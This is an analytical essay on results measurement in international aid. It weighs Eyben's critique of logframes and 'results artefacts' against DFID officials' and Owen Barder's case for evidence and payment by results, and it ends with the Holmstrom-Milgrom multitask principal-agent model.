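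The conveners heard many stories informally, but few people would write them down. Some feared for their jobs, and others did not want to give a sceptical press a reason to attack aid. So in April 2013 the network held a conference called "The Politics of Evidence", under a strict rule against identifying speakers afterwards. Participants brought cases from their own organisations, each about a tool for planning or reporting results. A selection appeared in July 2015 in *The Politics of Evidence and Results in International Development*, edited by Eyben, Guijt, Roche and Shutt.

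### A number for the logframe

Eyben became interested in these tools when the funder of her research programme at IDS issued new guidance on logframes, which required the programme to say how many policies it would influence or help to create. The programme had just published a paper arguing that policy is never finished, because the people involved go on contesting it, and so cannot be counted like pieces of paper. Eyben explained this to the official who handled the grant. The official told her to complete the matrix according to the guidance, so she made up a number.

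Nobody seems to have wanted this outcome. The official was following instructions, and Eyben knew that many of the funder's staff understood how the new logframe distorted programmes like hers. She was angry, and even angrier that she could find no person or department to be angry with.

This story is perhaps a little weaker as evidence than Eyben takes it to be. A funder with hundreds of grants needs some common format, and it is reasonable to ask researchers who hope to influence policy for signs that they are doing so, such as a ministry that changed a draft law after reading their work. The funder chose a poor indicator, but a better one may have existed. Still, the episode shows that a compulsory indicator can produce a figure that means nothing to the person who supplies it and perhaps not much to the person who receives it.

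Eyben and her colleagues built a general argument on cases like this. They call logframes, baselines, indicators, business cases and similar tools "results artefacts". Planners who use these tools must say what will count as a result before the work begins. The IDS form treated policies as separate, countable objects before anyone had asked the researchers what they thought a policy was.

The funder usually chooses the form that results measurement takes. In June 2014 the board of the Global Partnership for Education, an international fund for schooling in poorer countries, decided to pay out 30 per cent of its money only after recipients had achieved agreed results, including learning outcomes. Britain, the largest contributor, had pushed for a much higher share, along with Australia and the United States. The fund had cancelled the pilot phase, and Eyben thinks the donors were too impatient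 to wait for it. A board member who opposed the scheme wrote to her that recipient countries "certainly were not aware of what this means in practice".

Money only partly explains the decision. Many of the other board members were uneasy but found the proposal hard to challenge because everyone wants results. Once people feel this way, staff and grantees start enforcing the rules on themselves, without donors having to force them. At a workshop in Berne in May 2013, staff of the Swiss aid agency noted that colleagues could be overzealous in reporting numbers, even when the numbers were unnecessary and uninformative.

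Work on power relations then has to be listed on the form as a deliverable, or stop. Rosario León, whom Eyben quotes, was the intermediary between a consortium of grassroots groups and the government agency that funded it. Her team sometimes found allies among the donors. At other times it hid its true objectives and made sure it achieved the logframe's outputs, and the language of its reports matched its work less and less.

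A funder who discovered all this would probably ask for more proof, which would give the next grantee more reason to hide things. Eyben (2011), in *'Stuff happens'*, traced the results agenda to mistrust and predicted that it would make the mistrust worse. She gives a precedent from nineteenth-century Britain, where the government paid elementary school teachers according to their pupils' measured results, on the theory that public servants will not deliver value for money without incentives. The government abandoned the scheme by the end of the century, after the damage to children's education and the cost of checking the results had discredited it.

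### Power as an asset and power as a process

Eyben and Guijt use "power" in two senses. In the everyday sense, power is an asset that some people hold and use over others. Ministers and parliaments have it, as do foundations with money and think tanks with influential ideas, though less formally. On this view, the politics of evidence is a contest over who gets to define a result. Official agencies at the top of the aid chain have the most power, and local groups at the bottom have the least.

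They also treat power as a process that everyone is subject to, including chief executives and ministers. Many of the rules in aid have no identifiable author. They emerge from many interactions between people adjusting to one another, and they shape what seems normal to say in a meeting. Eyben and Guijt borrow a list of ways this happens from *Power and Organizations*, a 2006 book by Stewart Clegg and two colleagues. For instance, long chains of delegation keep senior people away from the effects of their decisions, and constant activity leaves staff no time to reflect. People who are subject to power also become complicit in exercising it, as Eyben did when she filled in her number.

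The same tool can be useful in one office and oppressive in another. A theory of change, for example, is a written account of how a programme's work is meant to bring about the change it seeks, and writing one can make a team notice its assumptions. Eyben (2013) argues in *Uncovering the Politics of 'Evidence' and 'Results'* that such tools sometimes become coercive because hierarchy blocks conversation. If a grantee cannot tell the funder that an assumption has proved false, the theory of change becomes one more requirement to comply with.

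If power is an asset, a reformer can try to move it, perhaps by giving grantees a veto over the indicators in their own grants. But if it is a habit that everyone shares, a new minister or rule will not change much until people notice what they are doing. The asset view is also much easier to test, because one can find out who voted for payment by results and how much they contributed. Eyben, however, holds that power produces resistance as well as compliance, so her theory fits both a grantee who fills in the form and one who refuses, and it is hard to think of anything a grantee could do that would count against it.

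### Transactional and transformational aid

The movement contrasts two ideas of what aid is for. Shutt set them out in her chapter on value for money, the British government's term for getting the most economy, efficiency and effectiveness from each pound. Eyben reproduces the scheme in full, and its main points are below.

| | Transactional aid | Transformational aid |
|---|---|---|
| What aid is | An investment by donors and taxpayers, who set the standard of good value | Part of a project of redistribution and social justice |
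| What it tries to achieve | Short-term results, often linked to the donor's own interests | Longer-term changes in power relations |
| The relationship | A contract to deliver services | A partnership based on solidarity |
| Who is owed an account first | Taxpayers and donor governments | Recipient governments and citizens |
| What people can know about outcomes | Everything, with the right methods | Some things are unknowable or emerge only along the way |

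A donor that reports how cheaply it buys malaria bed nets implies that development consists of donors delivering materials, according to *Towards an Alternative Development Management Paradigm* (Shutt 2016), a report for a Swedish government expert group. Helping a government develop its own long-term strategy against malaria might be transformational. In education, a transactional donor counts enrolments or test scores, while Eyben's informant on the education fund's board wanted schooling to help children imagine their world differently and act to change it.

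The table is rather unfair to the left column, because it lists the donor's selfish interests only on that side and few people who count bed nets believe that everything is knowable. Giving nets to people who can't afford them is also a form of redistribution. Shutt is more careful in openDemocracy's *Does value for money help or hinder search for social transformation*. She warns that narrow calculations might push money towards bed nets because their effects seem easy to measure, although nets are not necessarily the more cost-effective way to promote long-term development.

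In a blog post, *The political implications of evidence-based approaches*, Eyben and Roche (2013) suggested that donors prefer the transactional version because it keeps politics out of sight. A donor can present its aid as a technical intervention that rigorous trials have shown to work, tell taxpayers that they are getting the best value, and largely avoid appearing to interfere in another country's politics. Eyben and Roche call this an "anti-politics firewall". They object that it encourages donors to see poor people as subjects who need treatment rather than as citizens with political voices, and that it closes off discussion of why some people are poor. DFID's chief scientific adviser and chief economist replied to the post the next day.

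They add that the outsider doesn't really stay out of politics. For example, if most of the cases in the 60 courts were brought by landlords to evict tenants who have no lawyer, the case-tracking software would speed up evictions. An evaluator with a sound comparison group would still report that the project had worked.

But this argument is about trials, while the earlier one was about forms. The 2013 conference distinguished them by using a capital "E" for evidence of what works and a small "e" for evidence about performance, according to Africa Evidence Network's *The politics of evidence* (2020). Eyben's conference paper argues that the two have a strong "family resemblance" because both admit only verifiable and measurable facts as evidence. In practice they often conflict, since a good trial may show that a programme with excellent monitoring figures achieved nothing. A trial can also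 address political questions. The court evaluators, for example, could have compared how tenants and landlords fared.

### Eleven million schoolchildren

The movement's favourite example of a misleading result was the British government's promise in 2011 to secure schooling for 11 million children, more than Britain educates at home, "but at 2.5% of the cost". Eyben had read the review behind the announcement and thought the detailed plans were pretty sensible, but the press release worried her. She was in charge of redecorating a bathroom at the time, and planned to show value for money by getting two quotations. She wrote that donors were treating the complex problems of poverty like the bathroom job, where a customer can specify the result in advance, hire a contractor and inspect the work.

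A donor that funds a country's schools works alongside a government that pays most of the teachers, parents who buy uniforms, and perhaps other donors who are building classrooms. Evaluators therefore distinguish attribution, working out how much of a change is due to one donor, from contribution, showing that the donor was one of the causes. According to Oxfam's *DFID is 20 years old*, when the Labour government created DFID in 1997, it judged the ministry on its contribution to a set of international targets and did not hold it accountable for results it delivered directly.

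By 2011 DFID's procedure for managing results required it to attribute them to British aid. Country offices offered to achieve a set quantity of results, Shutt explains, and staff wrote these offers into the business case for each programme. Contractors bid for the work knowing how many children they would have to vaccinate or enrol. The targets went into logframes, reviewers checked them every year, and successful programmes often had to raise them. DFID then added up the figures for the whole agency, which meant deciding which children to count as its own results.

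Monitoring data can't reliably show how many children are in school because of British aid. Take an invented example in which a country has 10 million pupils and Britain pays for 5 per cent of its education budget. Britain could claim 500,000 pupils, in proportion to its funding. If the government would have found the money elsewhere, Britain has put no extra children in school. If British advisers persuaded the education ministry to abolish school fees, Britain may have added two million. The claim would be 500,000 in either case, and the programme that changed the policy would get no credit for doing so.

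DFID's annual report for 2011-12 dropped "securing" and used the phrase "supporting children to go to primary school". Eyben thinks that criticism, including the Big Push Forward's, may have contributed to this change. The new verb is more accurate, but a taxpayer can't tell from it what difference the money made.

### Two years to change a policy

One case in the book comes from Ola Abu Al Ghaib, who chaired a network of disabled women's groups and spoke to the 2013 conference by video link from Ramallah. The network wanted to give its members the time and space to build self-confidence before they entered national politics to claim their rights. She negotiated a grant from a UN agency that was committed to women's rights, but the agency insisted that the network organise its members into a national advocacy coalition and deliver measurable policy change, both within two years. Green, who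 reviewed the book, quotes her conclusion that the group "became a stranger in our own project".

Even though this is only the grantee's side of the story, it doesn't quite fit the rest of the critique. The UN agency set its target at the level of outcomes. It wanted political change, not a count of leaflets or training days, so the target was not an anti-politics firewall. Many people who want to improve the results agenda recommend this shift from outputs to outcomes, but it would not have helped here. On Abu Al Ghaib's account, the agency's mistake was to demand the coalition before the women were ready to run it.

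Another chapter describes evaluators who used participatory and visual methods to find out what children thought, but adults went on making decisions without regard to the answers. Eyben and Guijt conclude that such methods fail unless someone also works to change the social norms that make children easy to ignore. This warning applies to the movement as well as to donors, because the movement also recommends better ways of listening.

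A third contributor, whom Cochrane quotes in *The Politics of Evidence*, describes an organisation that made significant efforts to become more accountable to the people it was meant to help. Nobody outside the organisation had forbidden this, but the effort never became "mission critical", partly because growth in funding stagnated and other priorities became more pressing. The contributor also blames a failure to recognise how many different ideas of accountability existed inside the agency.

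### Playing the game to change the rules

By 2015 the movement's conveners had learned from their own meetings and a survey of practitioners that the results agenda could improve planning and learning as well as distort them. So instead of only pushing back, they chose to accept some of the donors' language and tools and use them for other purposes. The book's subtitle, *Playing the Game to Change the Rules?*, describes this strategy.

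Value for money was the main example. A donor that asks for it raises the question of what is valuable, and a grantee can try to answer differently. Some British NGOs interpreted the term in ways that suited transformational work, with help from DFID officials who were just as frustrated by their ministry's focus on economy and efficiency. Shutt suggests methods of analysis that give weight to things without a market price. Cochrane quotes a line from the book that value for money was "encouraging healthy and long-overdue debates" about what practitioners had to offer. The UN's human rights office similarly adopted the language of results-based management to improve its planning and evaluation, but firmly rejected the transactional idea of development that usually comes with it.

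Guijt's concluding chapter turns this into seven strategies, including understanding the politics of one's own organisation and letting front-line staff speak for themselves. She also wants to redefine "rigour" to cover the inclusion of less powerful voices and a better analysis of power. This goes too far. Leaving people out can make a study worse, but researchers could consult everyone in a district and still be wrong about why its courts had sped up.

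The strategy depends heavily on who is in post. In his summary of the book, Roche credited many of the successes to individuals who adjusted, revised or ignored the rules they had been given, and was cautious about how well collective action had worked. The official who dealt with Eyben's logframe did not help her, even if others in the agency may have been sympathetic.

Shutt describes a later attempt, in March 2016, when the monitoring manager of an international programme on government transparency asked her how to renegotiate its indicators. The two agreed that one indicator, the number of people the programme had "reached", did not really mean anything, but that they would probably have to keep it because DFID needed it for reporting to taxpayers. USAID, another funder, would allow changes to other indicators only if someone could find baseline data for the new ones retrospectively.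 Shutt and the manager discussed flexible targets, and decided that the manager should first find out whether the donors' staff and the external evaluators were sympathetic.

By then newer groups such as Doing Development Differently were promoting programmes that change course as they learn. Shutt found some evidence that such programmes could achieve better results than expected. But attempts to make these methods standard in large agencies had been disappointing, and she worried that the movement might become another well-meant top-down initiative.

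### Where Eyben and Natsios part

Both critiques appeared in 2010, and they agree on their central claim. Eyben quotes Natsios's argument that projects with measurable outcomes drive out projects without them, and Shutt uses his phrase "obsessive measurement disorder" for what British practitioners feared. It is easier for the two sides to agree because both use the word "transformational", though they mean different things by it.

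Natsios considers aid transformational if it leaves behind stronger institutions or better policy. The Big Push Forward used the word for change that challenges the power relations behind inequality, injustice and the denial of human rights, according to *The Politics of Evidence and Results in International Development* (IDS, 2015). These definitions can conflict, so a programme that meets one might not meet the other. A court that decides cases in six months, according to law, and against the government when the law requires it, would satisfy Natsios. Eyben would want to know whether a tenant could afford to bring a case there, and perhaps who had written the law. The definitions can also overlap, as in Shutt's example of a government that develops its own malaria strategy.

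Natsios and Eyben also disagree about the cause. Natsios blames American overseers and the laws they enforce. Eyben points to wider pressures, including agencies' wish to seem in control of an uncertain world, the need to justify aid to taxpayers, and competition for funds with private foundations. Britain's experience favours her explanation, at least outside the United States. In Shutt's account, DFID adopted its targets in response to public scepticism about aid, and auditors played little part. Roche noted that ICAI, the British watchdog, even criticised DFID's tools in 2015 for emphasising the quantity of results over their quality. But Natsios's diagnosis is much easier to act on, because Congress can abolish a programme audit, while it is less clear how anyone could deal with power that nobody in particular holds.

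Natsios and Eyben differ most over whose judgement should replace the indicator. Natsios would trust a technically trained aid officer in the field and have development specialists check the officer's work by interviewing the intended beneficiaries. In Eyben's terms, this leaves power with the donor, because an American official still decides what to pay for and American evaluators still decide whether it succeeded. She would rather have donors build long relationships with local organisations and let them set the priorities. Her model is SPARC, an Indian NGO that supports federations of slum dwellers. Its founder, Sheela Patel, wrote that its early donors trusted it and let poor communities set the priorities, and that SPARC and its partners now help some 750,000 households in nine Indian states.

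That sentence is a count of beneficiaries and probably the most persuasive in the passage, but it comes from a successful case. Eyben does not say how a donor should recognise a local organisation that deserves this much trust, or how the donor would find out it had chosen badly, whereas Natsios at least proposes someone who would check.

### Who was missing

The conveners were open about the weaknesses of their evidence. In their own survey, the professional group they belonged to, mostly academics and consultants, took the most negative view of the results agenda. Some conference participants would not present a case even verbally, others would not let theirs appear in print, and the contributors who did publish were careful about what they left out. There may well be worse stories than the ones in the book, but readers cannot check them. People who were content with their logframes also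 had little reason to attend. Eyben wrote in 2015 that there was still little systematic evidence, as distinct from anecdotes, on how the tools affected ideas of development. Cochrane adds that no contributor discussed human rights in detail, despite the talk of rights.

The most awkward gap is that the movement included few of the people on whose behalf it spoke. It had no money for participants' travel, so almost everyone at the conference was a consultant, a researcher, or someone who worked for an aid agency or on a project funded by one. Apart from the video link to Ramallah, grant recipients in poorer countries were largely absent, and Eyben and Guijt say they are largely absent from the book too.

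Eyben cites work by Sohela Nazneen and Maheen Sultan on how outside funding affected women's rights organisations in Bangladesh and Ghana. The leaders of these organisations thought that the quality of their relations with donors mattered more than any reporting tool. Donors' emphasis on management and reporting had even made their organisations stronger, especially where the donor had stayed a long time and trusted them. The same tools discouraged organisations from planning for social change when the money was short-term and unpredictable, and when donors had pooled their funds and no longer dealt with the organisations directly.

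## The case for measuring results in aid

In January 2013 two senior DFID officials answered the Big Push Forward on Duncan Green's blog at Oxfam. Chris Whitty, a doctor, was the ministry's chief scientific adviser and director of research and evidence, and Stefan Dercon was its chief economist. Eyben and Roche had opened the debate the day before, and they replied to the officials the day after. Green later said that no debate on the blog had drawn more readers.

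### Doctors who trusted their own judgement

In the post that accused donors of building an "anti-politics firewall", Eyben and Roche wrote that "evidence" had come to mean proof of what works, ideally from experimental trials. This usage had spread from British medicine into social policy after the 1997 election, because the new government wanted to show that it was not acting on ideology. They thought it had spread too far. Nick Black had argued in the *British Medical Journal* in 2001 that policy depends on institutions, values and beliefs as well as on research. Eyben and Roche also compared the "laboratories" of modern development, such as the World Bank's Gender Innovation Lab, with the 1930s, when outsiders spoke of Africa as a living laboratory.

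Whitty and Dercon (2013), in *The evidence debate continues*, called much of this a series of straw men, but they were happy to start with medicine. Whitty had trained when the last senior doctors to oppose evidence-based medicine were about to retire. They used to tell him that every patient was different, so nobody could generalise from a mass of data. They lost the argument, and over ten years the likelihood of dying from a heart attack fell by 40 per cent. Whitty and Dercon also credited research for the rapid fall in child deaths in Africa. Many small findings had each improved treatment a little, and doctors had abandoned practices that experts believed in but that failed when tested.

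The 40 per cent figure comes from a before-and-after comparison, and people may also have been smoking less. These two officials would probably not have accepted such evidence from a grantee. But their main argument, that experienced and intelligent people are often wrong about what works, doesn't depend on that figure. Wherever researchers have rigorously tested such people's solutions, many have turned out not to work, and it would be odd if aid were the exception. Some aid probably works better than its supporters think, much of it works less well, and some of it harms the poorest, but in fields with little evidence nobody knows which aid falls into which group.

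In their rejoinder, *Evidence and results wonkwar final salvo (for now)*, Eyben and Roche (2013) agreed that "we are all often wrong" and that patronising experts are a nuisance. But they worried about who would replace those experts, since researchers can also use their standing to ignore what other people know. Green (2013), in *So What do I take Away from The Great Evidence Debate?*, said more bluntly that the officials wanted to replace one kind of expert, the practitioner, with another, the evaluator. This objection has some merit, but unlike the doctors who patted Whitty on the arm, an evaluator who publishes a method gives other people a way to find mistakes.

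### Testing as a duty to the poor

The officials argued on moral grounds that the people aid is meant to help are more vulnerable than most to other people's bad choices. Even a harmless project that achieves nothing takes money and staff away from someone who badly needs them. Whitty and Dercon therefore welcomed the link between evidence and value for money that Eyben and Roche had complained about. They also accepted that this argument gave them a duty to tell ministers plainly when the evidence is weak or missing, so that ministers know they must rely on their own judgement.

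Eyben and Roche did not dispute that aid can do harm, but replied that a donor's management rules can too. They asked whether DFID had ever sent anthropologists to study how its policies on results and value for money changed behaviour inside the ministry and among its partners. British police forces had recently let researchers study them in this way. Whitty and Dercon chose not to write a second post, so they never answered. It was a good question because, by the officials' own standard, the results agenda was an intervention that experts believed in but few people had tested.

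### What counts as rigour

In their opening post, the critics cited Tony Harrison, a writer on British social policy, for the view that evidence-based methods suit the treatment of individuals but not whole communities, where people disagree about what the problem is. Whitty and Dercon answered that this ignored more than thirty years of work on methods. In a cluster-randomised trial, researchers randomly assign whole villages or courts instead of individuals. In a step-wedge trial, every group eventually gets the programme, and a lottery decides the order. In the court project, 15 courts a year could receive the case-tracking software over four years, and each year the evaluators would compare the courts that had it with those still waiting.

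The officials added that randomised trials are one tool among many and that some questions need qualitative work. Green was pleased to read this but doubted it, because evaluators kept telling him that DFID treated trials as the gold standard and everything else as inferior. That is hearsay, but he suggested that the officials could easily settle the matter by naming some anthropology they considered first-rate.

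Part of the quarrel was over the word "bias". Eyben and Roche had complained that evidence-based approaches are preoccupied with avoiding bias, and Whitty and Dercon invited them to complete the sentence "More biased research is better because…". To a statistician, bias is an error that pushes an estimate in one direction. Eyben and Roche meant that every researcher has a particular standpoint, and that studies should state their assumptions openly and include people with different views. Both problems are real, and solving one does not solve the other. Interviews with tenants might show that the evaluators had ignored evictions, but they would not correct an estimate that was too high because the best-run courts had volunteered for the software.

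### Studying power

The officials Whitty and Dercon saw no need to choose between technical work and political analysis. They argued that anyone who wants to help change a society needs good evidence about power, and that the findings often surprise the experts. Studies of quotas for women leaders in rural India had found benefits that many people did not expect. Researchers had struggled to find consistent benefits from decentralisation and community-run projects, although both sound admirable. Whitty and Dercon agreed that outsiders' actions always get mixed up with vested interests, and concluded that outsiders need to know what works where politics is biased against the poor.

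Eyben and Roche were unimpressed by the examples. They wrote that political sociologists had already asked more searching questions about the Indian quotas, and that a World Bank study of community participation had disproved myths that perhaps only World Bank staff believed. They wondered whether economists had to discover something before it counted as evidence. Their criticism is fair, but it also supports the officials' case. If the Bank's staff did believe those myths, a study they would take seriously was worth having, even if anthropologists learned nothing from it.

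Green noticed that the officials, in their answer, said that understanding power requires evidence but never considered whether understanding the use of evidence also requires analyzing power, which was the critics' main point.

### Where they still disagreed

Both sides thought politics mattered, several methods were needed, and little was known about how outsiders can change institutions. According to Eyben and Roche, the two sides still differed in their assumptions about how change happens, whether findings from one place apply in another, and what organisations do with those findings.

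The two sides drew opposite lessons about the predictability of change from the same examples. People know how to eradicate rinderpest, a cattle disease, and how to build a bridge over the Zambezi, but not how to end police corruption or violence against women. Whitty and Dercon attributed the difference to the decades researchers had spent systematically testing solutions to the first two problems. They noted that health policy has far better evidence than education policy, although both are social and political. Eyben and Roche thought the problems differ in kind, because corruption involves many people who disagree about what is wrong and react to whatever anyone tries. In their view, a practitioner therefore has to watch for openings and adapt.

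The comparison of health with education slightly supports the officials, because it suggests that neglect explains some of the gap. A trial also doesn't require anyone to predict each step by which a programme works, but it does need a reasonably stable programme and enough similar places to compare. A reformer who changes tactics every month inside a country's only police force can offer neither.

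Defenders of measurement have a harder time answering the objection that results may not transfer between countries. Whitty and Dercon admitted that it was fair to worry whether the Indian findings apply elsewhere. Drugs act in roughly the same way in most human bodies, but software that tracks court cases might shorten trials in one country and do nothing in another where lawyers earn more from delay. Studies in more countries would help, but a donor who has to decide this year must still rely on someone's judgement about how similar two countries are.

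The critics had the stronger argument about how aid agencies use evidence. *The role and politics of evidence in development* (Hulme and Yanguas, 2014) described a 2006 evaluation of the World Bank's own research, which found that the Bank publicised studies that supported its existing policies and ignored unfavourable ones. Hulme and Yanguas were writing on the day that ICAI criticised DFID for using evidence selectively. Driscoll's *The Results Agenda* reports another example from Alison Evans, who was ICAI's chief commissioner and defended the results agenda at a 2015 panel. She said findings strongly suggested that anti-corruption projects had little effect in communities, yet the projects kept their large budgets because they were politically attractive.

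Managers sometimes use research as intended. Hulme and Yanguas credit the success of Progresa-Oportunidades, a Mexican programme that pays poor families who meet certain conditions, to staff who collected data at every stage and adjusted the programme accordingly. About 500 readers voted on the exchange. The officials won by 34 per cent to 31, and many of the other voters chose the option for people who were totally confused.

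### Research on what works and reports on performance

Some of that confusion came from the exchange itself. Marcus Jenal, a reader whom Green quotes, observed that the critics were attacking the "partly absurd effects" of how agencies implemented the results agenda, while its supporters were defending the basic wish to know whether aid works. This suggests that the critics could be accused of confusing research on what works with routine performance reporting, and of blaming the research for the faults of the reporting.

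The opening post gives some grounds for it. Eyben and Roche wrote almost entirely about trials and evidence-based policy, then ended by asking practitioners how they experienced the "results" agenda, which for most of them meant logframes, targets and annual reviews. Someone who read only this post might think a randomised trial was much the same as the form on which Eyben invented a number.

The charge is fair comment on the blog post but not on Eyben's work as a whole, because she knew the difference. In her paper for the April 2013 conference, she traced the two histories separately before arguing for the "family resemblance" between them. Her 2015 account of the origins of results-based management does not trace it to medicine. It starts with principal-agent theory, the idea that people who do the work will pursue the investor's goals only when it suits them, so the investor has to supply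 incentives. It then covers "management by objectives" in Sweden and the United States, and the private-sector methods that governments began to copy in the late 1970s.

The officials also blurred the line between management and research, because they answered a complaint that was partly about management with an argument about research. They did not defend the promise to school 11 million children, or any compulsory indicator. The decline in deaths from heart attacks is a good reason to run trials, but it doesn't justify making a research programme count the policies it will influence.

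Owen Barder, a British development economist and strong supporter of the results agenda, had already explained in a February 2012 post, *What are the results agenda?* (Barder 2012), how research and reporting should fit together. He wrote that he did not want an impact evaluation of every project, just as he did not want a doctor to run a trial every time she prescribed a medicine. He wanted someone to have shown beforehand that the medicine works. An agency could then count its outputs and use the earlier research to estimate what they would achieve.

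This division of labour is sensible but much more demanding than it looks. Such trials exist for vaccines, but if nobody has shown that trained judges make courts faster, a donor learns very little about justice from an accurate count of 400 trained judges. Defenders of evidence should therefore be among the first to object when an agency reports such a count as a result. A reader can accept nearly everything Whitty and Dercon wrote and still agree with Eyben about her logframe.

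### Four reasons for wanting results

Barder wrote his post after a meeting in Berlin at which everyone supported results and, he realised, meant different things by it. He found four motives:

- **Justifying aid to taxpayers.** Politicians want to show sceptical voters that their money makes a difference. Many aid staff regard this as a necessary evil.
- **Improving aid.** Some professionals think that aid does good overall but could do much more if agencies moved money to whatever has the biggest impact.
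- **Managing agencies.** Senior managers want a reason to stop their organisations from spreading across too many countries and sectors.
- **Coping with complexity.** Institutions develop by trial and error, so a donor should watch the results and let people on the ground change the plan.

The first two conflict over how to treat failure. An agency that wants to improve has to find its failures and study them, while one that wants to reassure voters has good reason to keep quiet about them. John Burton, one of Barder's readers, disagreed. He thought a donor that caught failing programmes early would reassure taxpayers. He may be right, but agencies don't seem to behave as if he were. Richmond, then in charge of programme performance at Oxfam, wrote in *Theory's fine, but what about practice?* (2013) that large institutions design their systems to demonstrate success and that nobody wants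 to run the project famous for failing. She still thought the results agenda had done good. Five years earlier, evaluation staff had struggled to get senior managers to listen to them, and rigorous studies had since surprised Oxfam, some with better results than expected and some with worse.

The motives also imply different time horizons. Barder took seriously the fear that politicians' need for quick figures would favour bed nets over institutions, but he did not think the leading agencies had yet given in to that pressure. In *Seven worries about focusing on results, and how to manage them*, published in Norrag News in April 2012, he reported that several DFID staff had privately feared a rush to superficial projects but later told him it had not happened. This is weak evidence, because it comes from private conversations about one review of one agency's spending.

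A third conflict, which Barder leaves implicit, is between managers and experimenters. An agency head who wants to narrow the agency's work will naturally choose a few indicators and apply them everywhere, but people experimenting with ways to improve a court system need to be able to drop an indicator that turns out to be wrong.

In a comment on the Norrag News article, the evaluation specialist Rick Davies objected to the figures that Britain gave its taxpayers. He wrote that DFID worked mainly through other governments, so it should count the governments that had immunised a given share of their children. The total number of children immunised doesn't show who is responsible for the service. Barder replied that taxpayers keep asking what difference aid makes and deserve a simple answer. But Davies's measure is nearly as simple, and it would have given DFID some credit for institutions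 that worked.

Another reader, Tord Steiro, thought Barder had left out a fifth motive, showing results to the people a programme serves. A colleague of his ran a programme whose indicators were a nuisance for reporting to donors but had to stay, because the participants had agreed to them and would have pulled out if the programme could not show the changes they wanted. Here measurement gave power to the people at the bottom of the aid chain, which one would not expect from Eyben's theory of results artefacts. The case does not contradict her point that what matters is who chooses the indicator.

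### Results instead of paperwork

The most ambitious claim for measuring results is that it could remove much of what Natsios and Eyben complained about. Barder made this claim in September 2010, in reply to Natsios's essay and to the IDS meeting that launched the Big Push Back. In *Incentives, results and bureaucracy in aid*, Barder (2010) argued that taxpayers cannot see what aid achieves in a distant country, so they and their politicians insist on the next best thing, information about plans, purchases and milestones. He compared this to planting a tree and digging it up once a week to check the roots.

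A lack of information about results also lets bad aid continue. Some donors require recipients to spend aid on the donor country's goods, which Barder says reduces its value by 15 to 30 per cent. Exporters notice what they gain from this, but nobody notices that fewer schools were built as a result. If donors could see final results directly, the waste would be visible and they would have less reason to supervise every step.

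Nancy Birdsall had already drawn the same conclusion in her foreword to Natsios's essay. She and Barder took his evidence as an argument for measuring different things, while Natsios wanted to exempt some of the most important work from measurement.

Under Birdsall's Cash on Delivery Aid, a donor and a government agree on an outcome and a price. *Where have we got to on 'results-based aid', 'cash on delivery' etc?* (Green, 2015) gives the standard example of $100 for each child who completes primary school and takes a test, beyond the number expected to do so anyway. The government decides how to achieve this, an independent party checks the number, and the donor pays. According to the Center for Global Development, the only true preconditions are a good measure of progress and a credible way to verify it, so the government does not need a plan or adequate financial controls beforehand.

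In the Center for Global Development's *Barder on Post-Bureaucratic Aid* (2012), Birdsall applied Barder's four motives to her own proposal. She treated reassuring taxpayers as a by-product, and the motive she put in her title was complexity. Barder and Ramalingam argue in *If development is complex, is the results agenda bunk?* that complexity is a powerful reason to focus on results, provided that donors take account of the context, whereas critics often say that development is too complex for targets. If nobody knows in advance how to achieve a result, a donor does better to pay for the result than to insist on a plan.

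The argument is strong where the final result is easy to check, but Natsios would reply that it often isn't. Suppose the donor paid the justice ministry for every contract dispute decided within a year. Judges could earn the money by deciding carelessly, so the agreement would also need a measure of quality, such as the share of rulings overturned on appeal, and appeals take years. Meanwhile, the ministry would have to pay for the training itself. The Center for Global Development (2010) openly lists unintended consequences, waste and corruption, and difficulty measuring outcomes among the risks. Lindsay Morgan, who had written about such schemes for the World Bank, commented on Barder's post that a payment to the top of a government might never reach the many layers of people who have to do the work.

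It would not remove all the paperwork either, since procurement rules and financial audits would remain. Members of Congress would still want to know whether someone had stolen the money. Barder accepted that results could easily become one more thing to report. In his Norrag News article, he therefore asked donors to replace existing procedures with good results measures, and to trust their staff to change a programme without seeking approval.

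He also wanted far fewer evaluations of individual projects and a smaller number of large, rigorous ones, which donors would fund jointly because they can all use the findings. A programme costing more than perhaps £10 million could go ahead only if a rigorous published evaluation supported it, or if it was run as a trial with its own evaluation. Under this rule the $20 million court project would probably have to start small. That would suit the software, but the new rules of procedure apply to every court at once, so a strict reading of the limit would stop a donor from supporting them on any scale.

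Donors have barely tested the larger promise. DFID and Ethiopia began the first programme modelled on Cash on Delivery in 2010, in secondary schooling, according to the Center for Global Development's *Outcome-Based Aid*. Five years later, *Does Results-Based Aid Change Anything?* (Perakis and Savedoff 2015) examined it together with a vaccine programme, a fund for the Amazon and a health scheme in Central America. Few of the feared side effects had appeared, but the programmes were too cautious to show what would happen if recipients had much more freedom. This weakens the case for both sides, because a donor that keeps its old controls avoids the dangers of paying for results but also loses most of the benefits. The later verdict in the title of Devex's *How results based financing failed to live up to the hype* therefore applies mainly to cautious versions of the idea.

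The most prominent defence of measurement in 2026, Lisandro Martin's case for the World Bank's Scorecard, is more modest. The Scorecard's great merit is that the Bank publishes the results it expects beside those it has achieved, so anyone can see how far it still has to go on electricity, for example. A list of approved loans would not allow that comparison. But the totals come from project monitoring, so a scorecard of this kind cannot replace the paperwork that Barder and Birdsall hoped to abolish.

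## Does measurement push out work that is hard to count?

Natsios and Eyben agree that when a donor starts counting results, its staff and grantees drift towards work whose results can be counted. Barder doubted that this had happened at the leading agencies. The claim is sound in economic theory, where a well-known model explains why partial measurement should have this effect. Showing that it happened in aid is much harder, because the spending figures that critics cite have several other explanations, and some figures are evidence against it.

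### An agent with two tasks

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models a principal, such as an employer or a donor, who hires an agent to do several tasks and can measure some of them better than others. It opens with the argument over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected the bonus to make teachers work harder. Opponents expected teachers to give up on curiosity, creative thinking and good writing to drill the basic skills in the test. Both can be right, because a bonus changes both how much an agent works and on what.

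Take the simplest version, with two tasks. The agent gives them efforts t₁ and t₂, at a personal cost that depends only on the total. The principal cannot see the effort, only a measure of each task, x₁ and x₂, which equals the effort plus some random error. The principal pays a wage of

w = β + α₁x₁ + α₂x₂

where β is a fixed salary and α₁ and α₂ are the bonus rates.

An extra hour of work is equally hard for the agent on either task. The agent will therefore work on both only if an extra hour also earns the same on both, so the bonus rates α₁ and α₂ must be equal. Suppose that nobody can measure the second task. The principal cannot pay a bonus for it, so α₂ is zero, and any bonus for the first task, however small, draws the agent's attention away from the second. If the principal badly needs both tasks done, the best choice is to set α₁ to zero as well and pay a fixed salary, even though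 the first task can be measured well.

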